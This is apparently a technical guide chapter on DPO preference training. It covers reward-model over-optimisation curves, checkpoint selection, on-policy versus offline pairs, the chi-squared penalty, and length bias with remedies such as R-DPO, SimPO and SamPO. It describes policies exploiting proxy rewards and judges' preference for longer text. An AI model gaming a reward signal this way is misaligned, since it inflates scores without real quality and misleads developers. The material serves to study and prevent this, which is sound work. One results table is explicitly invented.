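A single run takes little compute, but tuning requires many runs. Yuan and colleagues tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method. One of their runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 hours, and their main experiments used four H100 GPUs, so four runs take roughly 110 GPU-hours. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tuned over three learning rates and two values of β. Covering that grid for all 21 datasets in its analysis takes 126 runs.

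Each candidate also needs to be evaluated on generated responses, because the measures that take little compute can favor worse settings. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings by the lowest validation loss, which measures how well the implicit reward predicts labels on existing responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Mistral's reward accuracy on held-out pairs was highest at β = 0.005, but that value had the lowest win rate of any DPO run on that model.

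## Detecting over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

Even with a good β and reference model, DPO can make a policy worse if training goes on too long. The loss can keep falling while the responses deteriorate, so to find the best stopping point, a developer has to save checkpoints (copies of the policy from different stages of training), generate responses with each one and judge them.

### Over-optimisation of a reward model

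Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers because human labels would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

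Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R\, d)$$

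Here α and $\beta_R$ are fitted constants that differ between the two formulas, and $\beta_R$ has nothing to do with the penalty strength β.

Adding a KL penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so two different methods with equal KL divergence may not have optimised equally.

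### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset). For each size they tried seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$, which has no gradient for a pair once its margin $m$ exceeds 1. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

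As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. With a loose penalty, the highest win rate came after about 25% of a single pass over the data, or roughly 23,000 pairs. With batches of 128, that is about 180 steps, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warm-up. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate fell. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

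Each run made only one pass over the pairs, so repeated passes can't explain the decline. But several pairs about the same post might have an effect similar to repeated passes, as they did when InstructGPT's developers shuffled their pairs.

The 1B model did worst. It reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same values of β and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. IPO runs also ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, so part of IPO's advantage may be that it moved the policy less.

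Each configuration was run only once, and a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so single points on these curves are unreliable. The evidence is that the same shape recurs across losses and model sizes, and also with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. Penalising length did not remove the decline.

In the *GroupDPO* runs, Olmo 3 7B's maths scores fell late in training. This suggests that newer models can decline in a similar way, although the GroupDPO loss compares groups of responses instead of pairs.

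### What the fitted law says about stopping

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_R \log d)$, to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

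The slope of the first formula is $\alpha - \beta_R - \beta_R \log d$, which is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_R - 1}$. Substituting this back gives a simple expression for the share of the maximum gain that remains at any other distance:

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = \frac{d}{d^*}\left(1 - \log \frac{d}{d^*}\right)$$

For the quadratic in $d$, the same calculation gives $\frac{d}{d^*}\big(2 - \frac{d}{d^*}\big)$. Since $R(0) = 0$, the gain is relative to the starting model.

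| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain under the logarithmic law | Gain under the quadratic in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
| half | 95% | 91% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| twice | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | below the starting model |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so finding it exactly isn't important. On both, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence loses much less performance than continuing to four times that value. If the win rates of two checkpoints are too close to tell apart, the earlier one is safer.

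These percentages are calculated from the formulas, not measured. The constants α and $\beta_R$ also depend on the model and the data, so the peak from one project does not apply to another.

### Reward accuracy does not predict win rate

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the usual training measures could have located the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs with a positive margin had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Within each model size there was no visible relation. The loss had no useful relation to win rate either.

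The loss depends on β. A pair with a log-ratio difference of 22 has a loss of 0.105 when β = 0.1 and 0.589 when β = 0.01, though the policy is equally far from the reference model on that pair in both cases. Losses from runs with different β are therefore not comparable, even on the same held-out pairs.

The scale is fixed within one run, but the loss still measures only how the policy ranks existing responses. The responses that the policy generates for users can get worse without any change in the loss.

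### Many policies have the same loss

The DPO loss depends only on differences between log-ratios, so it stays the same if a policy halves the probability of every response in the dataset for a given prompt. The freed probability goes to responses outside the dataset, and the loss doesn't depend on which of them receive it.

Rafailov and colleagues describe this using linear algebra, representing each pair as a vector with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response. The entry is +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Because there are vastly more entries than pairs, many changes to the log-ratios leave every margin in the dataset unchanged, and some move probability onto unseen responses.

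Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two pairs with opposite labels: one person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody judged $y_3$. If $h$ is the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h) - \log \sigma(-\beta h)\big]$$

It has its minimum of log 2 ≈ 0.693 at $h = 0$. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, this means that $y_1$ and $y_2$ must have equal probabilities, but these can be large or small:

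| Policy ($y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$) | Loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 0.693 | 1.08 |

The paper lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as equally good solutions. Strictly, the second is a limit, because the log-ratios are undefined when both probabilities are exactly zero. A policy that almost always gives the unjudged response has the same loss as one that never does. With RLHF, the KL penalty would distinguish between them.

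The conflicting labels are needed only to give the loss a finite minimum. With a single pair, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, but it still wouldn't change if both probabilities shrank by the same factor. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all judged responses to a prompt by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability among unjudged responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

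Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find by optimising a reward model fitted to the preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, and that DPO has other solutions that PPO cannot reach. So if PPO can exploit a flaw in the reward model, DPO can end up with the same flawed policy. The theorem describes ideal optima, and actual training runs may stop well short of them.

### Where the probability goes during training

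Even if a bad solution exists, training may not find it. In the three-response example, a policy that starts equal to the reference model already has the minimum loss. The gradients of the two pairs cancel, so the policy doesn't change.

A single preference pair can move probability to an unseen response, even in a very simple policy. Suppose each response has its own logit, the starting probabilities are 0.1 for $y_1$, 0.6 for $y_2$ and 0.3 for $y_3$, and the only training pair has $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one. DPO raises the logit of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount. After a change of 1 in each, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The unseen $y_3$ gained because $y_2$, which was likely at first, lost so much probability. After a change of 2, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.07 and 0.27, so the gain in $y_3$ was temporary.

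A language model's responses share parameters, so an update to one response affects others. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single preference pair, the probabilities of most other responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. DPO generalises this way, which is usually what a developer wants, but the same process can make bad responses more likely if the network represents them similarly to preferred ones.

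A typical long response has a probability of around $10^{-31}$, so almost all of a language model's probability is on unseen responses from the start of training. The practical danger is that training moves probability from good unseen responses to bad ones.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the explanation in a small artificial task where they could compute the probability of every sequence. A recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair, far less data than any real run uses, to exaggerate the effect. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a large share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data, whether β was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results, as expected if the loss leaves the outcome open. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't prove that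 the mechanism causes the Pythia models' falling win rates.

They suggest another reason why small values of β do worse, based on reading log-ratios as advantages. In that account, the value of a state is a soft maximum over the values of the possible next tokens, and a smaller β makes it closer to a true maximum. Suppose the reference model considers 100 next tokens equally likely, 99 of them have a value of 0, and the network overestimates the value of the last one as 1. The value of the state is then

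$$\beta \log\left(\frac{99 + e^{1/\beta}}{100}\right)$$

which is 0.02 for β = 1, 0.54 for β = 0.1 and 0.95 for β = 0.01. With a small β, one overestimated token is enough to make the whole state look valuable. DPO never computes these values explicitly, and the experiments don't separate this explanation from the simpler one that a smaller β lets the policy move further.

### Offline and on-policy pairs

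If unseen responses are the problem, sampling pairs from the policy during training should help, because the responses that become more likely are then judged too. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with IPO on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model provided the "true" labels. The offline policy trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the on-policy version, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and labelled new responses from the current policy. Both versions used the same loss and started from the same 770-million-parameter SFT model, so the on-policy run used no extra information about the true preferences.

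The on-policy version had a higher win rate than the offline version at the same KL divergence on all four datasets, and its peak win rate was also higher. The peak comparison doesn't depend on KL divergence being a fair measure of effort. The offline method also had the advantage of more tuning, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but used one fixed configuration for the on-policy runs. They measured win rates on 2,048 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Both versions eventually over-optimised, so on-policy sampling delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

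They then looked for the cause:

- **Variety of responses.** They saved all the pairs from an on-policy run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This brought little improvement, except on the general chat data, even though the pairs were the same. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- **Quality of responses.** They generated pairs with the final on-policy model, whose win rate was high, and trained the SFT model on those. It improved only slightly.
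- **Closeness to the policy.** Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better than pairs in which both came from later, stronger policies.
- **Ranking accuracy.** The offline policies classified 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The on-policy ones stayed below about 50% but generated better responses.
- **Model size.** The gap narrowed slowly in models with up to 11 billion parameters.

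The shuffling experiment is the most informative because it holds the data fixed and changes only the order. An early pair teaches the policy to choose between responses it might give at that stage, which may no longer be relevant by the end of training. The results come from T5 models, which are old and small by today's standards, but they agree with later experiments by Swamy and colleagues, in which on-policy pairs also gave better results without any new human labels.

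Xu and colleagues tried a less demanding form of on-policy training called iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generates responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. The trained policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. They used Llama 2 7B and a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately. Separate evaluation models measured safety and helpfulness, the latter relative to a published model.

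| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from a general SFT model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
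| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after the same further SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Bringing the starting model closer to the data helped, and so did generating new pairs. But iterative DPO made the model almost perfectly safe without making it more helpful, and a developer who tracked only safety would not have noticed the lack of improvement in helpfulness.

On programming problems, iterative DPO was worse than no preference training. It lowered the larger Code Llama model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, although test cases provided nearly perfect labels. When the model failed to write a correct program for a problem, one from the dataset served as the preferred response, so these pairs were only partly on-policy.

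### Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that existing methods over-optimise partly because the KL divergence is too weak a penalty. A dataset gives little information about responses that the reference model rarely produces, so a cautious method should avoid making those responses common. They measure how well the data cover a policy with the coverage coefficient

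$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 1 for the reference model itself. Suppose the policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1%. This adds only 0.01 × log 10,000 ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence but 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the coverage coefficient. If the pairs are samples from the reference model, the response appears in about one of every 500,000 pairs for that prompt, so its reward is mostly a guess.

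The chi-squared divergence equals $C^\pi - 1$, up to a constant factor. The method, χPO, combines it with the KL divergence. With a factor of one half on the chi-squared term, solving for the reward as in the derivation of DPO gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\big(\rho + \log \rho\big) + c(x), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The term $c(x)$ cancels between the two responses, so the only change to the DPO loss is that $\rho + \log \rho$ replaces $\log \rho$.

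With β = 0.1 and the rejected response's probability unchanged, the χPO margin reaches 2.2 once the preferred response is 20 times as probable as at the start. Under DPO, the preferred response must become 3.6 billion times as probable to reach the same margin. χPO therefore strongly limits how much a preferred response's probability can rise. But as a response becomes less probable, ρ, the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability, approaches zero and the two losses become almost identical, so χPO does little to limit how far the probability of rejected responses falls.

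Huang and colleagues prove that the number of preference pairs χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods without χPO's caution, the number of pairs needed generally depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. They also show that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't provide χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

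χPO's guarantee requires that the reference model generated both responses of each pair. Public datasets with responses from other models don't meet this condition. The three-response example is still a tie under χPO, because equal values of ρ for $y_1$ and $y_2$ give a margin of zero. The example lies outside the guarantee because a response with a reference probability of 1/3 would soon appear in data sampled from the reference model. An implementation must also handle very large ratios, because a log-ratio of 89 makes ρ overflow in 32-bit arithmetic.

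### How much more movement does a larger dataset allow?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the useful KL divergence depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theoretical model, rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and a prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. A policy with KL divergence $K$ then gains at most

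$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Moving beyond $K = \log(1 + 2pM)$ brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation. For $p = 1$, this limit is 9.9 with 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 with 100,000. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 11%.

The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the researchers' results, which came from tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments optimised explicit reward models by best-of-n sampling or by reweighting the reference model's responses, and did not include DPO. Different methods use KL divergence very differently, so neither 9.9 nor 12.2 is a sensible stopping target for a DPO run. The more useful conclusion is that a much larger dataset does not justify letting the policy move much further from the reference model.

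### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer should set aside prompts before training and split them into a development set for choosing the checkpoint and a test set for the final result. The developer should also save checkpoints often early in training. In a 720-step run like those on the Reddit data, saving every 40 steps during the first third would show a peak near step 180 much more clearly than saving four checkpoints over the whole run.

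At each checkpoint, the following quantities are worth logging:

| Quantity | Text needed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss and gradient weight | training pairs | finding setup errors and seeing how much gradient remains |
| Loss and reward accuracy | held-out pairs | detecting memorisation of the training pairs |
| KL divergence | responses from the policy | measuring how far it has moved |
| Win rate against a fixed baseline | responses to the development prompts | choosing the checkpoint |
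| Accuracy on maths, code or similar tests | responses to those tests | finding losses of ability that the judge misses |
| Mean response length and log-ratio of preferred responses | generated and held-out text | diagnosing the failures in the next two sections |

To estimate the KL divergence, one averages the log-ratios of responses sampled from the current policy at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. The log-ratios in a standard DPO training log do not estimate it, because they are computed on responses from the dataset. They can fall for both responses in a pair while the KL divergence rises.

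The choice between checkpoints should rest on the win rate, because it is the only general measure in the table that evaluates text the policy generates. The prompts, baseline, judge and sampling temperature must stay the same across checkpoints, and the order of the two responses should be random because judges can favour a response for its position. Because GPT-4 has biases as a judge, a second judge or a sample of human comparisons is a useful check on the chosen checkpoint.

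The following invented results from 500 development prompts show how to use these numbers:

| Share of one pass | KL divergence | Held-out loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.66 | 54% |
| 20% | 8 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 35% | 16 | 0.60 | 61% |
| 60% | 30 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 100% | 45 | 0.57 | 49% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would select the last one, which has the worst win rate. If two checkpoints get different verdicts on 30% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference in their win rates is about $\sqrt{150}/500$ ≈ 2.4 points. The checkpoints at 20% and 35% are therefore indistinguishable, and the one at 20% is preferable because it has moved less from the reference model. The drop to 56% is probably real, and the drop to 49% certainly is. A reasonable rule is to stop once two consecutive checkpoints have win rates more than two standard errors below the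 best so far.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest of many noisy win rates tends to overstate how good it is. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the highest measured win rate will on average be 1.5 standard errors above the true value, which is almost 5 percentage points with 256 prompts. The final win rate should therefore be measured on the test prompts, which were not used to choose the checkpoint.

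A developer can compare runs with different values of β or learning rates by plotting the win rate of every checkpoint against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If one run has a higher win rate at every KL, its settings are better. If the runs lie on the same curve, adjusting β and stopping early have the same effect, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the developer can use whichever is easier to control.

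If performance peaks at the first checkpoint, training is moving the policy too fast to find the best point, so a higher β, a lower learning rate or more frequent checkpoints are worth trying. If no setting improves much on the starting model, the preference pairs may be too different from the policy's own responses. In that case, experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest sampling new pairs from the starting model, even if its responses are worse than those in the existing dataset.

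## Checking whether responses merely get longer

DPO often makes responses longer, and GPT-4 and other judges tend to prefer longer text, so the win rate can rise even if the responses are no better. The added length can come from the loss, which sums token scores, or from the preference labels.

### How length enters the score

Compare a long response that has small log-ratios with a short one that has larger log-ratios:

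| | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 | 100 |
| Average log-ratio per token | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Sum of log-ratios | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The long response gets the higher score only because it has four times as many tokens. Averaging the log-ratios would reverse the order.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that a pair with a longer preferred response gets an inflated margin and therefore contributes more to training. The gradient weight works against this, since in the example it is 0.45 if people preferred the long response and 0.55 if they preferred the short one. But the number of tokens matters more than the weight, because when the long response is preferred, an update pushes 400 tokens up and 100 down.

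Training can therefore increase the margin without improving quality. If every token's log-ratio rises by δ, the margin changes by $\beta\delta(T_w - T_l)$, which is positive whenever the preferred response is longer. Making the end-of-response token less probable raises nearly all the log-ratios. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of ending its response at each position, so its responses average 100 tokens. If the policy halves this to 0.5%, the log-ratio of each continuing token rises by only 0.005, but the average length doubles to 200. Real responses don't end at random like this, but the end-of-response token did lose probability in Liu and colleagues' runs.

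### Length bias in the labels

People may also prefer longer responses, for good or bad reasons. Suppose labelers act as if each token added 0.0005 to the reward. If two responses were otherwise equally good, labelers would prefer one with 100 extra tokens only 51.2% of the time. But the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(0.0005\,|y|/\beta)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.005 per token, enough to almost double the average length in the example above. RLHF has the same optimum, so this amplification isn't specific to DPO.

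A developer cannot tell from the labels whether the preference for length is a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that this holds for any attribute of a response, because the same votes could come from a reward that includes the attribute or from labelers who are all biased towards it by the same amount. The developer therefore has to decide how much to value length.

When a reward model supplies the labels, the length bias can favour short responses instead of long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. A DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. A Llama 8B reward model from AllenAI showed the opposite pattern, choosing the correct answer 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise.

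To separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels, Lu and colleagues drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set with DPO and with their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The starting model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks. After training on the set with shorter preferred responses, the DPO model's average fell to 40.6%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. The SamPO model's average stayed at 49.7%. On the set with longer preferred responses, the two methods scored about the same, 51.0% and 50.8%.

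Both methods used the same labels, so the nine-point gap comes from the loss. One likely reason is that when the rejected response is longer, DPO lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises.

### The length term of Park and colleagues

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study the problem in DPO. It trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries. Preferred responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. Yet the trained policies' responses were about twice as long on average. They were longest with the smallest β, as one would expect from the formula for the optimal policy.

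Their remedy is to subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through unchanged and leaves one extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Later papers call this R-DPO. The extra term doesn't depend on the policy, so it changes only the gradient weight. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the weight starts at σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, it starts at 0.73.

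In tests with 256 responses per setting, the length term clearly shortened responses. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger improvements, of almost 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries, come from comparing runs with similar average lengths. In that comparison, the standard runs used β = 0.5 and the runs with the length term used a smaller β, so the gains combine the effects of the length term and a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model.

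Park and colleagues also followed two dialogue runs with β = 0.1 over two passes through the data. Standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of a pass, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept increasing. With the length term, the win rate improved steadily and ended higher, at less than 40% of the KL divergence and with responses almost half as long. The researchers suspect the early peak reflects GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

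The term requires a choice of α, and the paper's values range from 0.005 to 0.5. If α is larger than the bias in the labels, the optimal policy favours responses that are too short. The term may also have little effect when DPO runs over several rounds of new pairs. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), it reduced the average length only from 1,709 to 1,613.

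### Over-optimisation remains after the correction

Rafailov and colleagues added the length term to the Pythia 2.8B runs in their over-optimisation experiment. This shifted the curve, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At low KL divergence, raw win rates were lower than with standard DPO, although length-corrected win rates were higher. Length is therefore only one way a DPO policy can get worse, and a developer who corrects for it still has to choose a stopping point.

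They also fitted a linear regression of the log-ratio on length, using each policy's responses to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on simple features such as length. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a smaller β gives longer responses, because length can explain a large share of a small change.

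### SimPO: averaging without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's implicit reward with the average log probability of the response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad \bar\ell = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the averages for the preferred and the rejected response, and a response's reward is β times its average. The constant γ is the minimum amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Typical values are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.3 to 1.6 for γ. Dividing by length is essential because the reference model has been removed. Without this division, Mistral 7B generated long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%.

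Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested four starting models. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw one:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length term | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own SFT | 15.1 / 12.5 | 17.4 / 12.8 | 21.5 / 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 / 24.9 | 27.3 / 24.5 | 32.1 / 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, own SFT | 18.2 / 15.5 | 17.6 / 14.4 | 22.0 / 20.3 |
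| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 / 37.9 | 41.1 / 37.8 | 44.7 / 40.5 |

The length term made little difference except in the first row. SimPO won in all four rows, but in three of them its lead over DPO was larger in the raw win rate than in the length-controlled win rate, so part of the raw gain may come from length. SimPO's responses were about as long as DPO's or slightly longer.

SimPO drops the reference model, and with it the link to the RLHF objective and any explicit limit on how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that the loss could in principle become low while the model degenerates. Mistral 7B Instruct's score on the school maths test GSM8K fell from 40.5% to 35.3% with SimPO, but only to 40.3% with DPO. SimPO can also make responses too short. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on dialogue, the model's responses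 averaged 15 tokens, and some consisted only of "Sure!".

### Length-normalised DPO

One can also average the log-ratios and keep the reference model:

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} a_t^w - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} a_t^l\right]$$

This version is common in open models, usually with the larger β that averaging requires. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model trained this way with β = 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it for eight models, seven of them with β = 5. That paper also describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", which is wrong for the original loss.

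Averaging breaks the derivation when the two responses differ in length, because dividing the reward formula by length turns $\beta \log Z(x)$ into $\beta \log Z(x)/|y|$, which no longer cancels between them. The terms for a shared opening don't cancel either. Each token in it has a net coefficient proportional to $1/T_w - 1/T_l$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, this difference is −0.0075, so the loss pushes the opening's probability down. SimPO has the same side effect.

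Averaging also gives local errors less weight in longer responses. A wrong date in a 400-token response gets a quarter of the coefficient it would get in a 100-token one.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length-normalised DPO with more concise responses and more stable training. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that normalisation significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. That test started from a loss with unequal token weights, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary DPO. The paper also notes that normalisation effectively lowers β, which makes it hard to separate the effect of normalisation from that of a lower β.

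### SamPO: sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps sums but draws the same number of tokens from each response at random. Let $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$, and let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be random sets of $T_m$ positions:

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t \in S_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t \in S_l} a_t^l\right]$$

For the 400-token and 100-token responses above, SamPO uses all the tokens of the short response and samples 100 from the long one. The expected sums are 2.0 for the short response and 1.0 for the long one, so the short response now scores higher. On average, the margin equals the length-normalised margin times the length of the shorter response. Sampling adds noise to the margin and has the same side effect on shared openings.

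SamPO discards information by ignoring 300 of the long response's tokens in each update. If the label depends on a single wrong token in that response, the loss leaves that token out of 75% of updates. In Lu and colleagues' test, choosing the tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of sampling them at random removed the benefit.

They compared the methods on UltraFeedback, using AlpacaEval 2 for win rates and response lengths:

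| Training | Tulu 2 13B, length-controlled win rate | Tulu 2 13B, tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length-controlled win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| DPO with length term | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| Averaged log-ratios, rescaled | 14.5% | 283 | – | – |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
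| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

With averaging, Tulu 2's responses were 24% shorter than with DPO, and it scored only 0.5 points lower. SamPO had the highest win rates, but its responses were still much longer than the starting model's. On the Reddit summaries they were even longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. DPO didn't lengthen Llama 3's responses, so SamPO's lead there can't come only from preventing longer responses.

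This comparison comes from SamPO's developers, who kept most settings the same across methods. SimPO's very different results on the two models suggest that settings matter a lot. β also had a large effect within SamPO. In one-pass runs on Llama 3, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 33.1% to 26.7%. The evidence isn't strong enough to name one best repair. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another, which made responses 10–40% shorter.

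More recent work treats length as one bias among several. Ferrara and colleagues learn the size of the bias from the labels instead of fixing α in advance. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified labelers, this removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, without raising KL divergence or lowering judged quality. They also found that correcting the bias toward one attribute can leave the bias toward another in place, so a developer who corrects for length should still check formatting.

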